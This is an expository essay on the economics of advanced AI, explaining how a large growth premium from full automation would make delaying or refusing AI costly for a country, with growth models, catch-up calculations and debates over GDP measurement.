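# How explosive AI-driven growth would raise the cost of delaying or forgoing automation

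## Background on growth, automation and restraint

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. For most of history it was too slow to notice within a lifetime. Industrialization made it fast enough for children to live visibly better than their parents, and some economists and AI developers now expect another such jump. They argue that if machines come to do most of the work people do today, economies that use them could grow many times faster than any economy has before.

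Governments also have reasons to hold advanced AI back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that a system superhuman at software engineering could help a malicious user hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Restraint, meaning a state's deliberate choice to delay, limit or forgo advanced AI, may lower such risks, but it also reduces growth. The loss to a country that holds back while others do not depends above all on the growth premium, the yearly growth rate of economies that adopt advanced AI minus that of economies that do not. With a premium of half a percentage point, a ten-year delay would leave a country about 5 percent behind where it could have been. With a premium of nearly 30 points, it would fall behind at an unprecedented rate.

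### How fast economies have grown

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value an economy adds in producing goods and services in a year. GDP per head, which is GDP divided by the population, is the usual measure of how well off people are on average. Total GDP matters more for how much a state can spend on research or its armed forces. Growth rates of both normally exclude inflation.

A frontier economy uses the most productive technology available, and economists usually treat the United States as the frontier. Jones notes that US income per head has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which compounds to about a twentyfold increase. This growth has been surprisingly steady. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and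 the internet apparently did not change the long-run rate. Perhaps all of them were needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. Growth of 10 or 30 percent a year would break with a trend supported by 150 years of fairly good data.

Growth looks quite different over a longer span. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, gives rough dates for when the growth rate of world output first passed three thresholds, each ten times the last. The doubling times can be calculated from these rates.

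| Yearly growth of world output | First exceeded | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 5000 BCE | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | about 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | 23 years |
| 30% | never | 2.6 years |

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. This is somewhat faster than the growth of income per head at the frontier, because world output also reflects population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries. The bottom row shows Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, which is world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate since 1900. The rows above it show superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

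The record of the last 150 years suggests that growth will continue at a similar rate, while the record of the last 10,000 suggests another acceleration. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and more to the long record as the horizon lengthens. The older figures are shaky. *Global GDP over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2026) combines three datasets to reach back to year 1, and all its figures before 1990 rely on growth rates from historical reconstructions. The break around 1820 still looks solid. *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) finds pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration of the world economy until afterward. World GDP per head then rose 1,271 percent by 2020, a nearly fourteenfold increase that averages about 1.3 percent a year. This average is below the frontier's 2 percent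 partly because much of the world industrialized late, which opened the income gap that historians call the Great Divergence.

AI has not yet changed growth rates much. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1 percent that year and 3.4 percent the next, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). US output grew at an annualized 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace in three years. Khaleej Times, in *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), attributes the upward revision of that figure to consumer spending and to business investment, most of it related to AI. But that is a single quarter, and the investment is money spent on building AI, not output gained from using it. The Wall Street forecasts of 2027 US growth collected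 in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) range from 1.9 to 2.5 percent.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably comes from factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Nobody has therefore observed a growth premium of the size in dispute, and every large figure for it is a projection.

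### Capital, labour and tasks

Projections of this kind come from models that explain output by what goes into it. Labour is the work that people do. Capital is the durable equipment that people build in order to produce more: factories, tools, computers and, in this literature, robots and the machinery that runs AI. Output can also rise without more of either, through better technology or better organization. The name for output per unit of combined inputs is total factor productivity, and growth accounting separates its contribution from the rest:

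$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, $\alpha$ is capital's share of income (about a third), and $g_A$, the growth of total factor productivity, is whatever remains. If output and capital each grow by 3 percent and the workforce by 1 percent, capital accounts for 1 point of output growth, labour for about 0.7 and productivity for the other 1.3. *AI and the Economy* (2026) summarises such studies as finding that a country can grow for a while by using more labour, capital or natural resources, but that sustained growth depends mainly on productivity.

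Capital cannot sustain growth alone because of diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of an economy that keeps adding machines while the number of workers and the level of technology stay fixed. Eventually all the workers are fully occupied, and another machine adds very little output. The central technical issue is whether AI removes this limit, which economists frame in terms of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by about 2 percent. Below 1, the two inputs are gross complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other and the scarcer one limits output. Above 1, they are gross substitutes, and more capital can keep output growing even with a fixed workforce.

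A stylized calculation illustrates how much the effect of adding capital depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In an economy that starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, weighted equally in production, capital grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. With an elasticity of one half, output nearly doubles, and no amount of additional capital could raise it beyond double its starting level. With an elasticity of one, output rises tenfold. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, output rises about fiftyfold, and doubling the number of machines would nearly double it again.

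The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour currently seems to be no higher than one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek base this on a survey of published estimates. The economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have claimed that capital and labour are already gross substitutes, which would mean an elasticity above one. If so, growth should be accelerating and labour's share of income falling. Trammell and Korinek see no acceleration and only modest changes in the shares, which they think other forces can easily explain.

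The elasticity is an average over many kinds of work. To look more closely, economists model production as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In Trammell and Korinek's version, output requires every task, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. As long as machines are plentiful, firms use them for every task machines can do and assign people to the rest. If the share of tasks that only people can do falls from 50 percent to 25 percent, twice as many people are available for each of those tasks. Partial automation therefore acts like a technology that makes workers more productive.

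The tasks that remain can still form a bottleneck, a task or input that cannot expand quickly and so limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same approach to study what drives total factor productivity growth in key sectors of the US economy. In a draft whose numbers they call preliminary, they attribute this growth mainly to better machines. They estimate that, within tasks, the productivity of capital has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. On this account, automation mostly moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

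That process ends in full automation, when machines can do all economically useful tasks, mental and physical, including building more machines. Capital is then a perfect substitute for labour. New tasks for people keep appearing (nobody was a web developer in 1950). Trammell and Korinek think this makes full automation more distant than a count of today's automatable tasks would suggest, but doesn't prevent it. People have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks as well.

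GDP per head would become a poorer guide to welfare in such an economy. The same authors expect almost all of the extra output to go to the owners of capital under most forms of full automation, while wages might rise or fall. A country that declined AI could therefore forgo a great deal of GDP without its wage earners losing in proportion. A flood of new AI products could also make GDP figures ambiguous, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the physical expansion of factories, buildings and infrastructure separately. GDP also does not count years of healthy life, which Conversable Economist suggests could be a more important product of AI research than growth. A country that delayed AI might lose some of those years too.

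### Kinds of restraint

Holding back can mean a six-month pause on one kind of system or a permanent refusal of the whole technology, and an estimate of the cost of one is a poor guide to the cost of the other. A country that delays temporarily loses output and ends the delay some years behind, but the loss is limited if it can then copy what others have worked out. If it refuses permanently, the gap keeps widening for as long as automating countries grow faster. The two policies may be hard to tell apart at the start, because a state that waits for some condition, such as proof that a system is safe, does not know how long it will wait.

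The effect of holding back also depends on who else does so. Economists and strategists distinguish a country's absolute position, how well off it is compared with its own past, from its relative position, how it compares with its rivals. If rivals hold back jointly, they all forgo growth, but their relative positions stay roughly the same. A state that holds back unilaterally forgoes growth and also falls behind its rivals. Many possible agreements fall in between. A pact among three of five major powers, for example, is joint restraint among its members but works like unilateral restraint towards the two outsiders.

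Restrictions can also differ in scope. A state could ban all advanced AI or only some capabilities. It might allow narrow AI, built for one kind of task such as predicting protein structures, but forbid general agents, which carry out long and varied work on their own. It might allow robots in factories but forbid AI systems from designing their successors. These choices may sacrifice different amounts of growth. In Trammell and Korinek's review, automating production raises growth dramatically under nearly all standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone has an ambiguous effect, apart from hastening the point at which machines can automate production too. A state could also decline to develop advanced AI at home but let its firms buy AI services from abroad. It would then keep part of the growth but depend on foreign suppliers.

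### Declining to adopt and being unable to

A rich country that declines advanced AI already has the electricity, engineers, capital markets and customers to use it, so if it changes its mind, it only has to permit the technology. A poor country that goes without may lack most of these, and no change of policy will supply them quickly. A country may also go without because foreign suppliers refuse to sell it chips or access to models, even if it has the money and the will to use them.

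Nearly all the evidence on the effects of adopting technology late comes from poor countries, and it is an unreliable guide to what would happen in rich ones. Late adopters in the past often had weak schools, unstable governments or colonial rulers as well as old machinery, so their record probably overstates how much a deliberate delay would hurt a rich country. But it could also understate the harm, because those countries were following a technological frontier that advanced about 2 percent a year, and no country has ever had to catch up with one advancing 30 percent a year.

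The latest growth figures do not measure what a country loses by choosing not to use AI, though they could be mistaken for an early measure of it. In October 2026 the IMF noted a growing divergence between countries that benefit from AI and countries that it bypasses, and The Straits Times reported that just 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. But a war in the Middle East had meanwhile pushed oil above 100 dollars a barrel and several Gulf economies towards deep recession, and some of the countries that the IMF downgraded were energy importers with no part in making AI hardware. South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand were among the countries that gained, and they did so by selling that hardware.

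### Four views of the cost

People who study the question disagree widely because there is so little direct evidence. They hold four broad views, some of which are compatible.

- **Growth would multiply.** Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect forecasts of this sort from people close to the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* of 30 percent and beyond. Among academic models, a scenario by Korinek and Suh that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adopts has growth rising from about 2 to 18 percent a year as full automation arrives over two decades.
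- **The country that holds back would be outgrown.** This view takes fast growth for granted and adds that the gap would last, and that with wealth would go military and political weight.
- **The premium would be small.** Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years; their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates are far lower, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts them to about 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year.
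- **A delay is recoverable and worth its price.** Someone can hold this view and still expect very fast growth. It requires that a late adopter be able to copy the leaders quickly, and that the time bought reduce the dangers of AI by enough to justify the output lost.

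## How a growth premium turns into an income gap

A small difference in annual growth rates can produce a large income gap over twenty years, because each year's growth builds on the last. The gap between a country that adopts advanced AI and one that holds back depends on the size of the growth premium, how long it lasts, and what the slower country does in the meantime. The slower country might keep growing at its old rate, or follow the leader's path some years later. If growth depends on an economy's size, it might fall behind faster and faster because its economy is smaller.

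### Two constant rates

Suppose two countries start with the same income. One adopts AI and grows at a yearly rate $a$, while the other holds back and grows at $b$. After $t$ years, the ratio of their incomes is

$$\left(\frac{1+a}{1+b}\right)^{t}$$

If the country that holds back grows at 2 percent, the usual rate at the frontier, the adopter pulls ahead as follows.

| Adopter's yearly growth | Income ratio after 10 years | Income ratio after 20 years | Time for the ratio to double |
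|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.10 | 1.22 | 71 years |
| 5% | 1.34 | 1.79 | 24 years |
| 10% | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.2 years |
| 20% | 5.1 | 26 | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 11 | 128 | 2.9 years |

Doubling the time squares the income ratio, so the right-hand entries in the table rise quickly once growth passes 10 percent. By contrast, under Acemoglu's estimate of roughly 0.12 points of extra growth a year, the adopter would be only about 1.2 percent ahead after a decade.

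In each of these rows, the income of the country that holds back rises by 49 percent over 20 years, though it may still fall far behind its rival's.

Ending the delay does not by itself close the income gap. If two countries start equally rich, and one delays automation and grows at 2 percent a year for ten years while its rival grows at 20 percent, the rival ends up 5.1 times as rich. That ratio stays the same if both then grow at 20 percent. To catch up in another ten years, the country that delayed would have to grow at 41 percent a year. If the rival grew at only 3 percent throughout, 4 percent would be enough.

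This calculation assumes that a country that refuses AI also learns nothing from the countries that use it, which is an extreme case. A country could ban AI systems and still make a medicine or a battery that another country's AI helped invent. The calculation also assumes that the adopter reaches its new growth rate at once. A gradual rise would make the gap smaller in the early years.

### A fixed number of years behind

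A country that delays for a limited time might instead end up on the same growth path as the leader, $D$ years later. Its income today is then what the leader's was $D$ years ago. If the leader has been growing at a steady rate $g$, the follower is poorer by a factor of

$$(1+g)^{D}$$

If growth is 2 percent a year, a country that adopts automation ten years before another ends up 1.2 times as rich, a gap many people would hardly notice when travelling between the two. At 18 percent growth, the same ten-year lag makes the leader 5.2 times as rich as the follower, and at 30 percent, nearly 14 times.

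If one country trails another by a fixed number of years, the ratio between their incomes stays constant while growth is steady and widens when growth speeds up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to cyclists who reach a descent thirty seconds apart and move farther apart because both are going faster. The essay's historical example is Mali, whose income per head was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today, even though the new technology eventually spread around the world.

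### Latham-Proença's model of late adoption

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives the equations behind both that essay and an online calculator with adjustable assumptions. Rafael Latham-Proença makes grants for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to speed up growth in poor countries. He writes about countries that cannot adopt AI quickly, but the same arithmetic applies to the income gap for rich countries that choose to wait.

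He uses the task approach described earlier, with firms giving each task to a machine or a person, whichever does it more cheaply. If machines do a fraction $f$ of the tasks, output is

$$Y=\left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{AL}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

where $K$ is the stock of capital, $L$ the number of workers and $A$ their productivity. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. It corresponds to the elasticity of one discussed earlier, and the exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. If machines do 40 percent of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in capital raises output about sixfold. If they do 80 percent, it raises output about fortyfold. When machines do everything, output rises in proportion to capital, and growth equals the yearly output that a unit of capital produces, times the share of output invested, minus depreciation (the share of capital that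 wears out each year).

Machine costs, adjusted for quality, fall at a steady rate. Firms automate the easy tasks first and the hard ones as machines get cheaper. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, automation follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing down again. Users of the calculator set the length of the transition and the share of tasks that machines end up doing. Latham-Proença doesn't estimate the curve from machine costs because he considers them too hard to measure across software, robots and everything needed to run them.

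**The lag.** A poorer country follows the same curve later, because machines cost more there relative to people. If machine costs halve every $h$ years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is $R$ times less favourable in the poorer country, then

$$D = h\,\log_2 R$$

Coefficient Giving illustrates this with a robot that costs 50,000 dollars a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs 65,000 dollars, but loses money in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs 2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to the Lilongwe wage. But workers in poorer countries tend to complete fewer tasks a year, so the cost per task differs less than wages do. For a tenfold disadvantage and the same halving time, the formula gives a lag of about ten years. Latham-Proença considers this consistent with measured adoption lags, once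 he allows for how little poor countries use a technology after it arrives.

A rich country that chose to delay automation would face almost no cost disadvantage of this kind. Its lag would be roughly the length of its ban plus the time its firms then needed to install the machines and reorganize around them.

Growth at the frontier starts at 2 percent a year and reaches 18 percent under full automation. Latham-Proença interpolates between these two points, so that automating another tenth of the tasks that people now do multiplies growth (with depreciation added back) by about 1.13. Automating half of those tasks raises growth to 7.7 percent, and automating three quarters raises it to 12.1 percent. Nearly two thirds of the extra growth therefore comes from automating the second half. He chose this simplified interpolation because it is transparent, and he acknowledges that the task equation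 does not imply it.

### The gap a ten-year lag produces

The calculator compares two futures for the world's poor and middle-income countries, leaving out China. Together they have 5.4 billion people and an average income of about 4,200 dollars. In one they get AI's boost to growth when the frontier does, and in the other they get the same boost $D$ years later. Their ordinary growth is the same in both futures and cancels out. If $b(s)$ is the extra growth at time $s$, the gap between the two incomes is

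$$\ln\frac{y_0(t)}{y_D(t)}=\int_{t-D}^{t} b(s)\,ds$$

which is the part of the boost that prompt adopters have already had and late adopters are still waiting for.

In the central case, the transition takes 15 years, the lag is 10 years and machines eventually do every task. The gap stops widening after 25 years, when the late adopters finish their transition, and the calculation ends there. By then the boost is 16 percentage points a year, so the income ratio is $e^{0.16\times10}$, or 4.95. Late adoption leaves incomes at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. The ratio is close to the 5.2 from the simple lag formula, partly by coincidence. Latham-Proença compounds growth continuously, which raises the ratio, and counts only the extra growth from AI, which lowers it.

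Most of the gap opens after the first decade. Working through his equations year by year gives a ratio of only 1.04 after five years and 1.4 after ten, but 2.7 after fifteen and 4.4 after twenty. A government that judged the cost of waiting from the first few years would greatly underestimate it.

Discounting future income at 4 percent a year, he puts the total shortfall at about 1.25 quadrillion dollars, compared with current world output of about 110 trillion dollars a year. Cutting the lag from ten years to nine is worth about 42.6 trillion dollars. That is well below a tenth of the total because, in this model, each further year of delay reduces an income that earlier delay has already lowered, so the first year costs more than the tenth.

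### The settings that matter most

The final ratio depends only on the size of the boost multiplied by the length of the lag, so doubling either has the same effect. The table changes one setting at a time. The ratios follow from Latham-Proença's formula. The welfare losses are his own figures, in a unit in which a 1 percent rise in one person's income for one year is worth about 500 dollars.

| Setting changed | Final income ratio | Welfare loss over 25 years (quadrillions) |
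|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Lag of 20 years | 24.5 | 7.6 |
| 10% growth under full automation | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 30% growth under full automation | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| Half of remaining tasks automated | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Three quarters automated | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 30-year transition | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 5-year transition | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Doubling the lag to 20 years raises the welfare loss surprisingly little, because the gap then keeps widening until year 35 but the calculation stops at year 25. The length of the transition affects when the gap opens but not its final size.

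The 18 percent growth rate deserves the most suspicion. Latham-Proença takes it from Korinek and Suh's scenario and does not present it as his own estimate. In that scenario, a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and people invest 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent. If people invested 25 percent, growth would be only 2.5 percent. Korinek and Suh's households save so much because the return on machines is so high. That is reasonable within their model, but it means the headline gap depends partly on a guess about saving. Latham-Proença calls his central number "too fragile for a literal bet", but he has more confidence that fast growth at the frontier turns a modest delay into a large gap.

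### Objections to the model

Coefficient Giving cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI experts forecast roughly 5 percent growth in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly. Latham-Proença replies that such forecasts allow for regulation and other frictions, whereas his 18 percent figure applies only if machines do everything. He adds that 18 percent is not an upper limit, since growth accelerates without bound in some models of automated research. The reply is fair, but it means the fivefold gap also depends on full automation. With final growth of 5 percent and the same ten-year lag, the income ratio would be about 1.35.

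He concedes more to people who doubt that robots will master physical work. If AI automates only cognitive tasks, the acceleration fades early and poor countries can specialize in the remaining physical work. He says his argument then becomes much less important.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that late adopters have often failed to complete the transition. Many countries still lack reliable electricity, generations after its invention. Latham-Proença agrees that his assumption that late adopters get the same boost, only later, is probably too optimistic. A country that got a permanently smaller boost would fall further behind each year indefinitely.

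The lag could also be shorter than ten years. AI might supply the expertise that poor countries lack, for example by helping a Nigerian firm run a chemical plant without enough chemical engineers. Latham-Proença hopes so but doubts that this would outweigh expensive machines, low wages and unreliable power. Heavy regulation in rich countries would also shorten the lag by slowing the leaders, but he expects competition among the United States, China and Europe to prevent such restraint. He leaves out trade, capital flows and migration, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.

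The gap is hardest to predict after year 25. In the model, both groups then grow at the same rate, so the fivefold gap never closes. If AI's boost is temporary, the gap eventually disappears, because late adopters are still getting the last of the boost after the leaders have slowed down. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Late adopters might also grow faster than the leaders, as poorer countries do in classic growth theory. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but he expects much of it to come from machines that somebody owns and has to ship. This would be less of an obstacle for a rich country that could afford the machines.

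### Growth that depends on size

So far, the size of an economy has made no difference to how fast it grows. That might change if an automated economy can turn its output into more machine workers and more research, since a larger economy could then expand faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility with the equation

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

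where $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size and $k$ is a constant. Growth at each moment equals $k$ times current output, so this is a form of superexponential growth. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, and set $k$ at 0.01. Each economy's growth rate in percent then equals its size. The larger one starts out growing at 2 percent a year and the smaller one at 1 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
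|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

The ratio barely changes for the first 20 years, then grows more between years 40 and 45 than in the previous 40 years. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at year 50, so the equation must stop holding before then. The important figure is the size of the gap when physical limits start to slow the larger economy.

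A delay of the same length also becomes more costly the later it comes on this path. Suppose a second economy follows the same path five years behind the first. The first economy is 1.5 times the size of the second at year 40, twice its size at year 45 and six times its size at year 49.

Forethought, a research organization, gets this result by assuming that countries neither trade with nor copy one another, and then considers what happens when they do. It finds copying a fairly convincing objection, because other countries can imitate discoveries that the leader has to make itself. Small rich countries have kept pace with large ones partly by using ideas and machines from all over the world. The equation therefore best fits a country that rivals have cut off or that has cut itself off. Under the equation, the smaller economy never reaches the leader's growth rate, whereas with a fixed lag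 it eventually would.

### What a ratio of GDPs can hide

All these calculations use the ratio of two countries' incomes to measure how far one is ahead of the other. This works less well when the countries produce different things. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by the good's share of spending. A new good that people want, but whose output grows slowly, can therefore lower the average.

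In his example, an economy at first produces only food, and food output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, so they are better off. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Similarly, Horii (2024) finds in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that when new goods keep appearing, GDP can grow at a steady rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume.

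Trammell objects to using GDP to compare possible futures with different technologies, as Latham-Proença does when he compares prompt and late adoption in the same countries. A comparison between an adopter and a country that bans AI could run into the same difficulty if the ban keeps many new goods out of the shops. Trammell does not conclude that GDP is useless. In any given year, people in countries with higher GDP per head usually live better, and within one country a richer decade is usually a better one.

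Better statistics would solve only part of this problem. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the benefits of new and free goods to GDP, and uses choice experiments to value products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras. Trammell welcomes this kind of work but thinks no single index can track how well off everyone is, because people's tastes differ and change as they get richer.

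Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the largest forecasts. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) says measurement errors are unlikely to be large and systematic enough to hide growth above 30 percent a year. Trammell agrees that self-replicating robots would probably make GDP grow much faster, but he also thinks production of every existing good could explode while GDP grows more slowly than it does today.

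A state worried about its rivals could therefore be misled by their GDP growth. An adopter's robots might build factories and drones at enormous speed while its consumers spend most of their money on new services whose supply grows slowly. Its measured growth could then look moderate even as its capacity to arm itself multiplied. Conversely, a country's GDP could soar because of goods with no military use. Trammell recommends choosing a measure to fit the question, such as energy consumption for how fast an economy is using up physical resources. Output of electricity, chips and machinery may be more informative than GDP for comparing what two states could do to each other.

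## The case that full automation would multiply growth

The case for very fast growth starts from the fact that an economy can use part of this year's output to build more machines, but not to create more adult workers. The resulting shortage of workers causes the diminishing returns described earlier, and it would disappear if machines could do all the work. The economy could then use its output to build machines that produce more output, and growth would no longer be limited by the time it takes to raise new workers.

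Davidson argues that a similar loop drove growth for most of history. Extra output supported a larger population, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop, and growth soon settled at a roughly constant rate. AI systems that could replace workers would restore the loop, with machines in place of the extra people.

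### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest possible version, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ the fixed number of workers, $B$ what one worker produces in a year and $A$ what one machine produces in a year. Output is measured in machines, so $A$ is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Total output is what the machines produce plus what the workers produce, so the billionth machine adds as much as the first.

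If people invest a share $s$ of output, and a fraction $d$ of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows by $sY - dK$. Once machines produce nearly everything, $Y$ is close to $AK$, and machines and output both grow at the rate that Latham-Proença's model also uses for full automation:

$$g = sA - d$$

Suppose that each year a machine produces output worth half its cost, people invest 40 percent of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out. Growth is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10 percent a year, and it continues indefinitely without new technology or more workers. In today's economy, the same investment rate would raise growth only temporarily.

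Steady technical progress produces steady growth today, but in this model it makes growth accelerate, because the level of technology, $A$, is part of the growth rate itself. If $A$ rises by 1 percent a year, growth in the example goes from 10 percent to about 16 percent after 25 years and 23 percent after 50. This superexponential growth does not require unusual scientific breakthroughs.

People might respond to such wealth by consuming more and investing less. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, because the return on investing keeps rising. The initial growth rate still depends heavily on saving, as it does in Korinek and Suh's scenario.

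### Scarce land and resources

Machines also need space, energy and minerals, which investment cannot multiply. Trammell and Korinek therefore add an input in fixed supply, which they call land, and assume that it earns a constant share of income. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the share that goes to inputs people can accumulate, and $g_A$ the growth rate of technology. In steady growth, the accumulable inputs grow as fast as output and contribute $\bar\alpha g_Y$ to its growth. Technology contributes the rest, so

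$$g_Y = g_A + \bar\alpha\, g_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_Y=\frac{g_A}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

Capital earns about 33 percent of income today, and the other inputs to production are fixed if the population is constant. Technology growth of 1 percent a year then produces output growth of 1.5 percent. Full automation would let people accumulate every input except land. If land earned 5 percent of income, the inputs that can be accumulated would earn the other 95 percent, and the same technology growth would produce output growth of 20 percent a year, more than thirteen times as fast.

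| Share of income earned by fixed inputs | Output growth with 1% technology growth |
|---|---|
| 67% (labour and land today) | 1.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% (land after full automation) | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |

Small differences in the assumed share of income going to fixed factors, such as natural resources, lead to large differences in predicted growth. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not rising appreciably. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur throughout the crust at low concentrations, so an economy with enough energy could extract them.

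The assumption that land's share stays constant is harder to defend over a very large expansion. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses for an economy 30 times larger. The economy would reach that size in a century at 3.5 percent annual growth and in about 13 years at 30 percent. If machines cannot make up for scarce resources, resource owners would collect a growing share of income and growth would slow. Trammell and Korinek accept that this may happen eventually, but they still expect a substantial period of acceleration first if machines soon take over both production and research, because growth would start to slow only after the resource owners' share had risen far enough.

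The formula also gives the rate at which growth eventually settles, which can take a long time to reach. In the earlier example, the growth of the machine stock takes 22 years to rise from 10 to 15 percent. Adding land with a 5 percent share extends that to about 60 years. For a country considering a ten-year delay, how quickly machines could reproduce at the outset therefore matters more than the eventual 20 percent.

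### What the main models give

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson modeled an economy with machine intelligence and found that it would grow 45 percent a year, with output doubling every 18 months. Without machine intelligence, the same model gives 4.3 percent. He called his assumptions conservative. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, research does not speed up, and there are diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together. But he also assumed that capital never wears out and that new machines are available instantly.

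Nearly all of the acceleration comes from one further assumption, that computer prices halve every two years. Cheaper computers add little to growth while computers do only a small part of the work, but once computers replace labour, each fall in their price makes the whole workforce cheaper to expand. His growth equation gives the following results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to Hanson's assumptions | Yearly growth with machine intelligence |
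|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Computer prices halve every 2.5 years | 37% |
| Computer prices halve every 4 years | 25% |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% |
| People keep a fifth of labour's role in production | 31% |

The 2.5-year figure is the time AI hardware prices take to halve, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If prices stopped falling, machine intelligence would barely change growth, so the 45 percent figure depends on computing progress continuing long after computers come to dominate the economy.

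Hanson also mentioned his earlier projection, based on historical growth rates, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He warned that the projection was very uncertain, and world growth in 2025 stayed near its usual rate. This counts against extending old trends to predict when growth will accelerate, but not against the model itself, because machines had not replaced most labour by then.

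Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computation they require and let machines take over progressively harder ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines reach it in 20 years in the baseline scenario and in five in an aggressive one. Growth then runs at roughly ten times the rate in a business-as-usual scenario, in which people always have some tasks left. The figure of about 18 percent discussed earlier belongs to this family of scenarios.

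In this model, fast growth can begin before machines do everything. Once there are too few machines to do all the tasks that could be automated, people and machines compete for the same work. An extra machine is then worth as much as an extra worker, and the economy behaves like the simple model above. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. A government that mainly wanted to protect wages might accept that loss.

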